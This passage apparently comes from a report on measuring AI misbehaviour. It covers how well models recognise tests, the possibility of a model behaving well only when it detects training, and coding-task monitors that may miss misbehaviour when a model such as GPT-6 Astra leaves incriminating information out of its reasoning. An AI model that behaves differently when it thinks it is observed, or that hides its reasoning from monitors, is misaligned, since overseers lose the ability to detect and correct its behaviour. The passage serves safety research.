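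Ordinary tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one of the clues. These figures show that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether it behaves differently as a result. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's own reasoning also mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In simulated deployments, the rates were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure of test recognition.

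Wu and Hilton discuss the more worrying possibility of a model that looks for signs of deployment and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a small chance of appearing. The behaviour could be far too rare to find by sampling, which is one reason they want better methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. An estimate over such a distribution might show that the behaviour is possible, but it would not give the rate in use.

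Even with realistic prompts, the measured rate depends on the grader. Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to judge whether it intended to deceive. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.
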